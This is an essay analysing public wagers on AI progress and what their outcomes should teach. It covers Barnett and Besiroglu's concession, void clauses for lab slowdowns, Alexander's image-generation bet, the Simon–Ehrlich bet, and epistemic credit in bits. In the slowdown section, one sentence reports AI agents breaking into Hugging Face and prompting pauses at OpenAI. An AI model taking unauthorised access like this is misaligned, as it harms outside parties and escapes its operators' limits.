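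One reader raised a harder problem. The sceptic and the optimist might have believed 40% and 80% from the first day. If neither changes their mind, one still pays the other $100 after two years, because the original odds were closer to the sceptic's view. Besiroglu replied that whoever gets the better odds expects to profit from any bet, which is true, but it means the payment doesn't show which bettor was right.

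Another reader asked why opinions should move towards the truth if nobody can test the claim in the meantime, and suggested betting on nearer events instead. This objection is weaker for a bet on benchmarks, because new scores appear every few months. It would be serious for the bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan, who could easily still disagree about the end of the world on 31 December 2029.

When Barnett announced his two bets, he didn't mention the two-year option. If he and Besiroglu had used it, they would have made their first reports in April 2024, but by then both had given up.

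### Barnett and Besiroglu concede

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. He didn't think he had lost yet, but thought he very probably would. He expected that any win would be on a technicality and not very interesting. He had also told his and Besiroglu's readers that he wasn't looking forward to years of people declaring victory early. He didn't ask Besiroglu to join him, and Besiroglu waited until December to concede.

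Conceding early was generous. If the pair had a 90% chance of losing each bet, waiting would have cost them an average of $400 on the 2026 bet, where each side staked $500, and $300 on the 2030 bet, where they could lose $500 or win $1,500. Conceding cost them $500 on each bet, so they gave up about $300 in total, but the winners got the money while they could still use it. One of the winners promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

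The same winner accepted the concession but reserved the right to reverse it, and the payment, if the world turned out unexpectedly well. This posed no risk to Barnett, since only the winner could reverse the concession and doing so would cost the winner money. But it was unclear whether the winner would return only what he had received or pay his own stake as well. Bettors should specify whether a concession is final, and people who bet as a pair should agree beforehand whether one can concede for both.

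### Was conceding right?

One of the two milestones that would lose Barnett and Besiroglu the 2026 bet certainly occurred before the deadline. Christiano, whose criteria the bet used, accepted that the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 met them.

MATH is the best candidate for the second. In May 2024 Google reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics scored 91.1% by making 256 attempts at each problem and then selecting an answer. The terms allowed repeated attempts on MATH, but not training on its test problems.

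Readers of the offer had argued about this. One linked to a study as significant evidence of contamination in MATH. Another replied that the researchers had made the problems harder by changing the numbers, and hadn't checked how much worse people did on the new versions. He also mentioned a fresh set of simpler problems, on which the GPT and Claude models did nearly as well as on the familiar ones. The study therefore doesn't prove much, but a strict opponent could have demanded proof that Google's training data contained no MATH problems, and Google would have struggled to provide it.

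The other five are less promising:

- On MMLU, GPT-4 averaged 86.4% across 57 subjects, which leaves room for several below the required 80%. Faulty answers in a single subject could keep even an excellent model from qualifying.
- No known training run came near 10^30 operations. The $1 billion alternative is harder to rule out. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 100,000 chips would have to work on one model for about 139 days.
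- APPS required someone to publish a score. On the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett named this as a way he might still win, because people could stop reporting results on the old benchmarks.
- The dishwashing robot and Tesla's self-driving software do not appear to have met their standards.

So the pair most likely lost the 2026 bet, and therefore the 2030 bet too. If MATH didn't count because of contamination, and nobody could prove that any of the other conditions had been met, they would have won the 2026 bet even though AI had reached gold-medal level in mathematics. Barnett had said he wouldn't find this sort of technicality interesting, and he was right to concede.

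The timing of his concession was less clearly right. When he conceded, some readers expected the MMLU and billion-dollar training run milestones to decide the bet against him. Those are still two of the harder milestones to prove, and the mathematics results that probably decided the bet came later. In February 2025, traders on the market still gave the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 2% chance of winning the 2030 bet.

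### Cancelling a bet if AI companies slow down

One reader who wanted to take the 2030 bet asked for a clause voiding it if there was evidence of a "deliberate or coordinated slowdown" in AGI development by the major labs. He didn't expect a slowdown, but he didn't want to bet money against one. The worry is sensible for someone who thinks AI is dangerous, because a slowdown might save lives but would also make him more likely to lose the bet.

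The clause changes the value of the bet, however. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, and that the opponent has an 80% chance of winning without one and 30% with one. His overall chance is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%.

Without the void clause, he should expect to lose $100 by staking $1,500 against $500. With the clause, the bet stands only if there is no slowdown, and he should expect to gain 0.8 × (0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $1,500), or $80. Barnett had particular reason to ask for better odds in exchange for the clause, because he expected regulation to be one of the things that would delay transformative AI.

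#### GPT-4 and the pauses of 2026

After OpenAI revealed how long it had delayed releasing GPT-4, another reader asked whether the delay already counted as a deliberate slowdown by a major lab. The person who had proposed the clause wasn't sure, since OpenAI seemed to have built the model as fast as it could and then taken its time testing it.

OpenAI's delay of a release shouldn't have counted, because the clause was about development by several labs. Traders also distinguished release from development on Manifold's *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement*, which asked whether either company would say by mid-2023 that it intended to delay some AI research for safety reasons. One trader thought GPT-4 had already settled the question. Others replied that holding back a finished model doesn't slow down research inside the company, and the market resolved NO.

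The pauses of 2026 are a harder case because they did affect training. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

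Read literally, the clause probably covers this. OpenAI and Anthropic are both major labs, they acted deliberately, and the proposal said "deliberate *or* coordinated", so they didn't have to act together. But two weeks is about 0.5% of a bet that runs from April 2022 to January 2030, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its pauses. It would be strange to cancel the whole bet over an interruption that may not have changed the result. OpenAI set no end date for the September pause, which would be a better reason to cancel if it lasted.

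Public support for a slowdown shouldn't trigger the clause by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and that one of them, Leo Gao, said labs must coordinate to slow the race. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". These statements are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a company can agree with them and keep training.

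#### A better void clause

The proposed clause also had no cut-off. Barnett and Besiroglu had probably lost by July 2025, and if they hadn't conceded, they could have pointed to the pauses of August 2026 and asked for their money back. A better version would be:

*The bet is void if, before either side has won, at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI publicly confirm that they have stopped training models more capable than their existing ones, for at least six months in total, because of safety concerns or a law. Delays in releasing finished models do not count.*

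The parties can negotiate the numbers. Three companies may be too many if one of them is far ahead of the rest, and six months matters more in a two-year bet than in a ten-year one. The parties would also need to agree on whether the companies have to stop at the same time, and on what happens if one of them closes or merges with another. Under this wording, the GPT-4 delay and the pauses in August 2026 would not cancel the bet.

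Instead of cancelling, the bettors could move the deadline back by the length of the pause, so that a short interruption wouldn't void a bet someone had nearly won. This works less well for the person who asked for the clause, because if the pause lasted for years, he would still have money staked on AI progress after it ended. He might want an extension for short pauses and cancellation for long ones.

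## One bet judged under different rules

Scott Alexander's bet on AI-generated pictures began in June 2022 and ran for its full three years. During that time, people tried the same five prompts on one image generator after another and argued about the results, leaving an unusually good record of how much the outcome depended on the date and the judge.

The bet was about compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, was bad at this. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the right shapes and colours but muddled what went where. He expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor offered to bet, because he thought that the problems were central to what AI couldn't do and that truly solving them might be as hard as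 building human-level AI.

Alexander proposed the terms, which he reprints in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post on his blog. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator available, and Alexander would decide which one that was. Each prompt named a style and a scene:

- Stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
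- Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one image had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI closely, would judge if they disagreed. (Surge AI, a company whose workers rate the output of AI systems, put Alexander's possible winnings at $3,000. The terms he reprints specify $100, and that is what he asked Vitor for in 2025, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.)

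"Correct in every particular" sounds demanding, but ten attempts make it much easier. Suppose a generator gets each scene right in only 7% of its images. The chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − 0.93^10 = 52%,

so it would win the bet about half the time. If it had only one attempt at each prompt, it would need to be right 50% of the time to do as well. One of Alexander's readers noted that three good images out of 50 could be enough, which made Vitor's side of the bet bolder than it looked.

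### Three years of judging

In September 2022, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had succeeded with the cat, llama and farmer prompts. PARTI, another Google model, had succeeded with two prompts. Its eleventh image for a third was also right, but only the first ten counted. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had not succeeded with any.

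Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced them with robots in the prompts. He wrote in 2025 that he and Vitor had agreed to this. Vitor denied it in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, and Alexander accepted in the blog's *Open Thread 390* that he had slightly changed the terms without consulting Vitor. The change mattered because Imagen never received the agreed wording of any of the three prompts it was supposed to have passed, so a literal judge could have rejected all three on that basis alone.

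Alexander also judged the farmer generously. The robot's only farming feature was a little hat, but he accepted this because the robots were an extra demand. In the same post, he refused to give DALL-E 2 credit for a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. Each decision is reasonable alone, but he held DALL-E 2, which was supposed to fail, to a higher standard than the model that could win him the bet.

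Many readers, including Gary Marcus, disputed the victory. Edwin Chen of Surge then asked ten of the company's raters to check the images. Nine approved the best cat picture. The ten split evenly on the best llama because the bell looked like a globe and the robot might have been holding it. None of them saw a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge concluded that only one prompt had clearly passed and that the bet should continue. Even if one more rater had accepted the llama, Alexander would have been one prompt short. He retracted his claim, writing that most people thought one or two of the prompts had succeeded. The archive page *Edwin Chen* reproduces his note.

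(The raters may have judged only the four images per prompt that Alexander had published, instead of all ten. He had made sure to include the best one, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242* that the other six didn't change much.)

Surge also tried a stricter test, in which raters described each picture without knowing the prompt. Nobody mentioned a bell on the llama's tail, but nobody mentioned that the robot was looking at the cat either, even though the cat prompt passed easily when raters could compare the picture with the prompt. People leave out details they can see, so blind descriptions are a poor test of whether a detail is there.

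#### The 2023 forecasts

Forecasters then began predicting whether a model would win the bet by the end of 2023, with Chen as the judge. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a forecast of 90% from 85 people. Alexander reports a prediction-market figure of 62%. The two numbers may come from different sites or dates, but most forecasters expected him to win in 2023.

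*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) found that neither model met the bet's terms. Five raters judged ten images per prompt from each model. All 50 Midjourney images failed. DALL-E 3, which had no trouble drawing people, succeeded with nine of its ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images. It never put the key in the raven's mouth or the bell on the llama's tail.

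The astronaut images narrowly failed. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture saw a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been. Alexander would have won if a single image had got both details right.

Traders were furious. One wrote "Are you kidding me?" and another called Chen an asshole. Chen's ruling follows from the words "correct in every particular", though a floating fox would understandably annoy someone with money or reputation at stake. The Metaculus question also depended on whether a model would win to his satisfaction, and he had published a detailed example of his standards in 2022. He wasn't hostile to Alexander's side, since he still expected a model to win by 2025.

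#### The final images

In December 2024 Alexander looked at images from Google's Imagen 3 and scored it three out of five, exactly enough to win. Another user who tried Imagen 3 counted four. Alexander wanted Chen to confirm the result but couldn't reach him, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

On 1 June 2025 a reader generated pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander judged all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that he had "clearly won". Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

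| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander, with Gwern's approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama | Yes | Split 5–5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Astronaut | No | No | No, but close | No | Yes |
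| Farmer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Vitor conceded, but he was unhappy about how Alexander had treated him. In 2022 he had woken up to hundreds of comments about a bet that was apparently over, and nobody had asked whether he agreed. He did not remember an apology, although the retraction included the words "Sorry to Vitor and others". In 2025 Alexander apologised and admitted that he had announced a result, retracted it and announced one again without consulting Vitor.

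### The same record under four rules

The agreed terms were a snapshot rule, under which only the best generator on 1 June 2025 counted. Read literally, they made Alexander's claim in September 2022 premature even if Imagen's pictures had been perfect. But he, Surge and the forecasters all treated the bet as one a model could win at any time. This simplification is natural when AI keeps improving, but it did not improve on every prompt. Half of Surge's raters accepted Imagen's llama picture in 2022, yet more than a year later all ten llama pictures from the newer DALL-E 3 failed.

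The table below applies both kinds of date rule to the record. The strict judge uses Surge's standards. The lenient judge uses Alexander's standards from September 2022 and would also accept one of DALL-E 3's near misses with the fox. The third column shows who would have won if the bet had ended in June 2024.

| Rule | Three-year bet | Two-year bet | What the three-year bet suggests about speed |
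|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, strict judge | Alexander wins in June 2025 | Vitor probably wins | AI learned to do this within three years |
| Snapshot, lenient judge | Alexander wins in June 2025 | Alexander probably wins | AI learned to do this within three years |
| Any-time, strict judge | Alexander wins by June 2025, perhaps months earlier | Vitor probably wins | It took between 19 months and three years |
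| Any-time, lenient judge | Alexander wins in September 2022 | Alexander wins | It took three months at most |

Alexander wins the three-year bet in every row, but each row shows something very different about the speed of progress. Under the lenient any-time rule, his win may show that Vitor underestimated the AI of June 2022, without showing how fast AI improved afterwards. Google had announced Imagen in May, the month before the bet, and Alexander himself wrote that AI had probably reached the required level before he and Vitor shook hands. In 2022, he took the result as a triumph for people who expect rapid advances.

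Under a strict judge, Alexander's original forecast of "a few months" looks much too optimistic, and Vitor looks better than the final score suggests. Vitor wrote that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and that he would have won a two-year bet. He is probably right about that if the judge was strict, although nobody seems to have formally tested the models of June 2024.

A single check at the deadline can't show which of these histories happened. Alexander and Vitor could have learned more by making three $100 bets, with deadlines in June 2023, 2024 and 2025. A strict judge would probably have given Vitor the first two and Alexander the third, leaving Vitor $100 ahead. A lenient judge would probably have given Alexander all three, leaving him $300 ahead. Who made money would therefore have depended on the judge's standards, which didn't affect who won the actual bet.

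An any-time rule also needs a judge who is available throughout. Chen had stopped answering by the time Imagen 3 arrived, and nobody else with an independent panel replaced him. Another user had reported a success in September 2024 but couldn't remember all the details. Casual tests are also not very conclusive. After the bet ended, one reader said that Flux, a model from August 2024, had drawn a harder scene perfectly on its first try, while another found that it failed nearly all of the original five scenes.

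#### How strict is strict?

Surge never rated the GPT-4o images, so we can only guess how it would have judged them. It might well have rejected the basketball picture, but that would still have left four successes. Alexander's readers found other faults. One complained that the lines between the pieces of stained glass didn't always join up, as the metal strips in a real window must, and that the fox had no proper snout. Another saw nothing to show that the background of the cat picture was a factory.

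If a single judge had upheld all of these objections, only the llama picture would have passed, and GPT-4o would have scored one out of five, the same as Imagen in 2022. That would have been far too harsh, and the readers mostly accepted that Alexander had won. But "correct in every particular" has no natural limit, because someone can always find another detail to dispute. Alexander and Vitor could have avoided some of these objections by listing in advance the five or six details each picture had to include.

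A strict judge might also have worried about contamination, since the prompts had been public for three years. Alexander answered that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty, which is good evidence against memorisation. One reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the picture convincing. GPT-4o still failed when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven all at once, so it had met the bet's criterion without fully solving the problem Vitor had described.

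### The Simon–Ehrlich bet on metal prices

The result of an older bet depended more on its dates. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted in *The Population Bomb* that a growing population would exhaust the earth's resources. Simon thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages. He let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and bet that their prices would fall.

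Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains the terms. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more in total in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

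Our World in Data takes this to mean that the $1,000 basket lost $576, but its own figures for the five metals imply that the basket fell by only about a third. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives a fall of 36%. That is consistent with the cheque if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars, because consumer prices had risen by nearly 60% over the decade.

#### Running the bet again

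Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, examined who would have won if the two men had bet in other years. They took US Geological Survey prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2008, adjusted them for inflation, and calculated how the value of a basket with equal dollar amounts of each metal would have changed over the ten years from every possible starting year. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 bets that lasted 25 years. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst of the 99 for his side.

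Those 99 bets overlap, so they provide less evidence than 99 independent bets would. A bet from 1950 to 1960 and one from 1951 to 1961 share nine years of price changes, so they usually have the same winner, and only ten separate decades fit into the period. An earlier analysis by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, used separate decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five of the ten by large margins. Kiel and colleagues' data also end during a boom in commodity prices, and 1998 to 2008 was Ehrlich's best decade.

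Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as a short sale of Ehrlich's metals, in which Simon would profit if their prices fell. They simulated many repetitions of the bet with different possible price movements. Simon won 37% of them, according to the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). Emmett and Grabowski also thought Simon had taken an unnecessary risk by letting Ehrlich pick a few materials. If he believed that resources in general were getting cheaper, he should have bet on as many as possible, so that an unusual price rise in one or two would matter less.

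Metal prices go up and down, so a later deadline can turn a win into a loss and back again. Alexander's bet had only one likely turning point, because AI abilities rarely disappear. Vitor wins if the deadline falls before that point, and Alexander wins with any later deadline. The judge's strictness moved the turning point by as much as three years. Researchers checked whether Simon was lucky by repeating his bet on a century of price data, but they can't do the same for Alexander because image generators don't have a comparable history.

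#### Prices over a century

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data judged each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time. If the original bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980, but tin and tungsten had fallen so far in price that Simon would probably still have won.

She thinks ten years was too short to test either man's view. Simon's first challenge was about raw material costs "in the long run", and wars and recessions can move prices for a few years without any change in how much metal is left in the ground. She finds that prices have fluctuated around a fairly steady level for more than a century, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. She therefore sides with Simon, because flat prices fit his prediction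 of a fall poorly but fit the prediction of a sharp rise from growing demand much worse.

Human Progress measures abundance instead of price, which favours Simon more, and finds that the average abundance of the five metals has grown 36.5% faster than the population since 1900. If the bet is judged on prices, the starting date still matters over such long periods. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* compares real prices in 2024 with those in 1900 and 1980, but leaves out tungsten. Ehrlich would have been right about tin but wrong about copper in a bet running from 1900 to 2024, and the reverse in a bet running from 1980 to 2024.

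## How much a settled bet should change anyone's mind

Simon won his bet with Ehrlich, but nobody could tell from the result alone how much more to trust him about resources. That depends on how likely each man had thought the result was, and the terms of their bet included no probabilities. Christiano and Yudkowsky did give probabilities for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so anyone can calculate how much the result should raise their trust in one relative to the other.

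### One bit for Yudkowsky

Epistemic credit is the extra trust a forecaster earns over a rival by giving the actual outcome a higher probability. It is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the forecaster's probability for what happened divided by the rival's. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now trust them in that ratio. Counting credit in bits, where one bit is a factor of two, is convenient because credit from separate questions then adds up.

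Christiano gave an AI gold medal an 8% chance and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%. The credit at stake was therefore

- log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold
- log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits for Christiano if none did.

Someone who trusted both men equally would shift to 67% to 33% in Yudkowsky's favour after a gold medal, but only to 52% to 48% in Christiano's favour without one. This asymmetry is fair because both men expected AI to fail, so a failure would hardly have distinguished them. Each man's own probabilities implied that he would come out slightly ahead on average, by 0.05 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky and 0.04 for Christiano.

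Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want credit for more than a factor of two if AI succeeded. He suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher probability in advance, so that Christiano would get more credit if AI failed. The table shows how the credit changes with the two forecasts.

| Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Credit to Yudkowsky for a gold medal | Credit to Christiano for none |
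|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 1 bit | 0.13 bits |
| 32% | 8% | 2 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 67% | 33% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 16% | 10% | 0.68 bits | 0.10 bits |

The last row uses Christiano's 10% for the end-of-2025 version, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had described. A small difference in wording would have reduced Yudkowsky's credit by about a third.

Nobody earns credit on a question that only one person has answered. Christiano gave an AI perhaps a 20% chance of a bronze or silver medal, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave no figure for either, so neither man earned credit on those questions.

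A reader of Christiano's post put the chance of gold at 30%, which by the same formula earned 0.9 bits relative to Yudkowsky and 1.9 relative to Christiano. When asked why, the reader said the estimate was mostly an intuition that the problem would be easier than people thought. The score depends only on the probability, not on how the forecaster arrived at it, which is one reason to be careful with a single result.

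### Whether to double anyone's weight

Christiano wrote at first that someone who gave him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. One reader thought a factor of two was far too large, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and proposed about 1.05 instead. The reader would also have given more credit for a gold medal in 2022 than for one in 2025, a difference that a single probability for all four contests does not capture.

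Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling to a footnote. He still endorsed the method in general, but gave two reasons to adjust less. People already have other evidence about the two men, and it isn't independent of this result. The prediction also compared only a few hours of each man's thinking, but people want to know whose broader picture of AI is right.

The second reason can account for most of the gap between 2 and 1.05. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the two forecasts came from the men's broader pictures of AI. Otherwise the forecasts were guesses unrelated to those pictures, and the chance of gold was 12% whoever was right. The likelihood ratio for the broader pictures is then

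(0.1 × 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.12) ÷ (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.12) = 1.07.

So the reader's figure is reasonable for Yudkowsky's views on AI as a whole, but a factor closer to 2 makes more sense for his next forecast about AI and mathematics.

Yudkowsky's credit is also only relative to Christiano. Christiano was uneasy because he believed most people in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability even higher than 16%. He would have preferred a question on which Yudkowsky held the unusual opinion and he himself was closer to 50%.

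### What Christiano said he would learn

Christiano also announced how a gold medal would change his own forecasts:

- His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%.
- His probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%.
- He would give some more weight to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and suspect that his own error bars were too narrow.

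The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. He must therefore have thought a gold medal about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. So four contests without a gold medal should have lowered his 25% estimate to about 23.7%. This change is tiny, but a forecaster who makes only the large upward revisions will end up too confident.

He added that his update would be somewhat smaller if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. Both systems won gold in 2025 without solving problem 6, so by his own statement he should have moved toward 40% and 50%, but not all the way.

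Christiano was just as explicit about the limits of the result. He called the prediction a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the outcome would reveal little about the nature of intelligence. It couldn't test whether extrapolating trends works, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It was also a poor test of his belief that progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it mattered little to the economy.

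These limits were more persuasive because he stated them in February 2022, when he expected to win. If he had first mentioned them in July 2025, they would have looked like excuses. Even so, one reader said after the result that they had lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

The bettor in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* drew a different lesson from the same event. He seems to have thought that little fundamental would remain once AI could beat humans at mathematics. For him, a gold medal justified a much larger update than Christiano's 15 percentage points. He reports that his opponent, Michael Vassar, asked how to turn a win into "people actually updating". Christiano's post suggests having both sides write down beforehand what they will believe if they lose.

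### What the odds reveal about the bettors

Most bettors on AI have published their stakes but not their probabilities. The break-even formula uses the stakes to calculate a minimum for each side's confidence. The figures below, for five of the bets, ignore interest and any change in what money is worth to the winner. The optimists are those who bet that AI would reach the milestone or cause the boom.

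| Bet | Optimists' stake | Sceptics' stake | Optimists' break-even | Sceptics' break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu's, to 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's, to 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | 25% |
| Alexander and Vitor's | $100 | $100 | 50% | 50% |
| MacAskill and Moll's | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | 80% |
| Marcus and Brundage's | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | 9% |

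Bettors are easy to misread. Barnett expected to lose his 2030 bet, but because he took the side against rapid progress, he looked like someone who thought the milestones were unlikely.

Barnett's concession is therefore weak evidence against his judgement. Suppose he saw a 70% chance that two or more milestones would be met, and his opponent saw an 80% chance. The outcome would then favour the opponent's forecast by log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.7), or 0.19 bits. If Barnett had put the chance at only 10%, it would favour the opponent's by 3 bits. Barnett would have paid the same $500 in both cases.

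Taken literally, Brundage's odds mean he was at least 91% sure of winning. But he and Marcus both pledged to donate whatever the outcome, so the odds are weaker evidence of his confidence.

Suppose both men would have given that money to their own favourite charities anyway, and that Brundage thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning would gain him the equivalent of $400. His break-even probability is still 91%, but if he were only 70% sure, he would expect to lose $920 with the pledge, compared with $4,600 on ordinary terms. Someone might pay $920 to make a public point. If he thought the two charities equally good, he would lose nothing whatever the outcome, so accepting these odds would not show how confident he was.

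Marcus and Brundage say that they wanted to contribute to public discussion, not to make money. They also say that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and they warn against inferring Marcus's beliefs from them. That warning is correct, because Marcus should accept such odds whether he thinks he has a 10% chance of winning or is certain to win.

Nobody can say how much credit Brundage or Marcus will earn from the bet unless Marcus publishes his probability that AI will succeed. Suppose Brundage's probability is 91%. If AI succeeds, his forecast will score 4.2 bits better than that of a rival who said 5%, but only 0.9 bits better than that of one who said 50%.

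### Alexander's prompts and the claim about compositionality

Even a precise probability applies only to whether a bet's criterion is met. Alexander wrote in his July 2025 victory post on Astral Codex Ten that he had bet on AI mastering "image compositionality", but the terms required only three good pictures from five prompts. The next day, Marcus (2025) agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality.

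Marcus called Alexander's argument a motte and bailey, in which someone proves a modest claim and then declares victory on a bolder one. According to Marcus, Alexander reasoned that because the prompts have something to do with compositionality and AI now does well on them, AI has mastered compositionality.

It is debatable whether Alexander drew that conclusion. His post also shows GPT-4o failing a harder prompt, and he admits that AI might never handle arbitrarily complicated prompts as people can. But his opening sentence supports Marcus's reading, and he was more careful in an earlier declaration of victory, where he said he didn't want to claim that Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality" (quoted by a commenter on Marcus 2022).

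#### Marcus's evidence

Marcus argued that success on the five prompts was a poor guide to general ability, partly because developers could have trained on them. He complained that Alexander hadn't addressed this. Alexander's post didn't, but in the comments he reported similar results on new prompts. One of Marcus's own tests supports Alexander. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene it is unlikely to have memorised.

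Marcus also wrote that GPT-4o did worse on prompts that nobody had discussed before. But the prompts it failed on were harder as well as newer, so it's unclear whether novelty or difficulty caused the failures.

His point about small samples is stronger. A single output rarely reveals how a system produced it, and Alexander had only five prompts. A model that could draw just 55% of such scenes correctly would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right on the first try, so GPT-4o's success rules out a very low accuracy rate but not a mediocre one.

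Marcus's best evidence is his counterexamples. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times running. In one picture the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. GPT-4o also made mistakes labeling the parts of objects and misdescribed its own pictures.

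This refutes mastery, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can't combine parts at all. If it draws each character correctly 80% of the time, independently, it will get all five right in 33% of its pictures and fail four times in a row 20% of the time. Some of the errors may also occur because almost every person in its training data has two arms. One could test this by asking for a one-armed person alone, and then for five ordinary characters in a specified order. If GPT-4o failed mostly at the first, its trouble would be with unusual bodies, and if mostly at the second, with composition.

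#### The argument about goalposts

Alexander complained that critics keep moving the goalposts. Whenever they said a task needed real understanding, he wrote, AI went on to do it with better pattern-matching. He had described this cycle in *My Bet*, when he explained why he took Vitor's bet. In his account, a company releases an impressive AI, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence. Then a later model succeeds.

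He has a good case about the individual examples. In the comments on his victory post, one reader reminded Marcus of a puzzle he had used against GPT-2: if everyone in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives in Springfield, what follows? Current models easily answer that Peter loves Susan. Marcus replied that public examples, which developers can train on, are not a good general test.

Marcus was already using this standard in 2022, so he didn't invent it after losing an argument. He told Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the question was whether the general kind of failure would recur, not whether the same strings of words would produce it. Vitor also seems to have found fault with the bet before he lost. A commenter who appears to be Vitor wrote under the 2022 post that taking the best of several samples made the AI's job too easy, and that he had realised this shortly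 after making the bet.

Marcus's standard has no obvious point at which an AI meets it, because any system fails at something. To learn from it, the two sides would have to specify how often an AI can fail, and on what range of prompts, without its failures counting as general.

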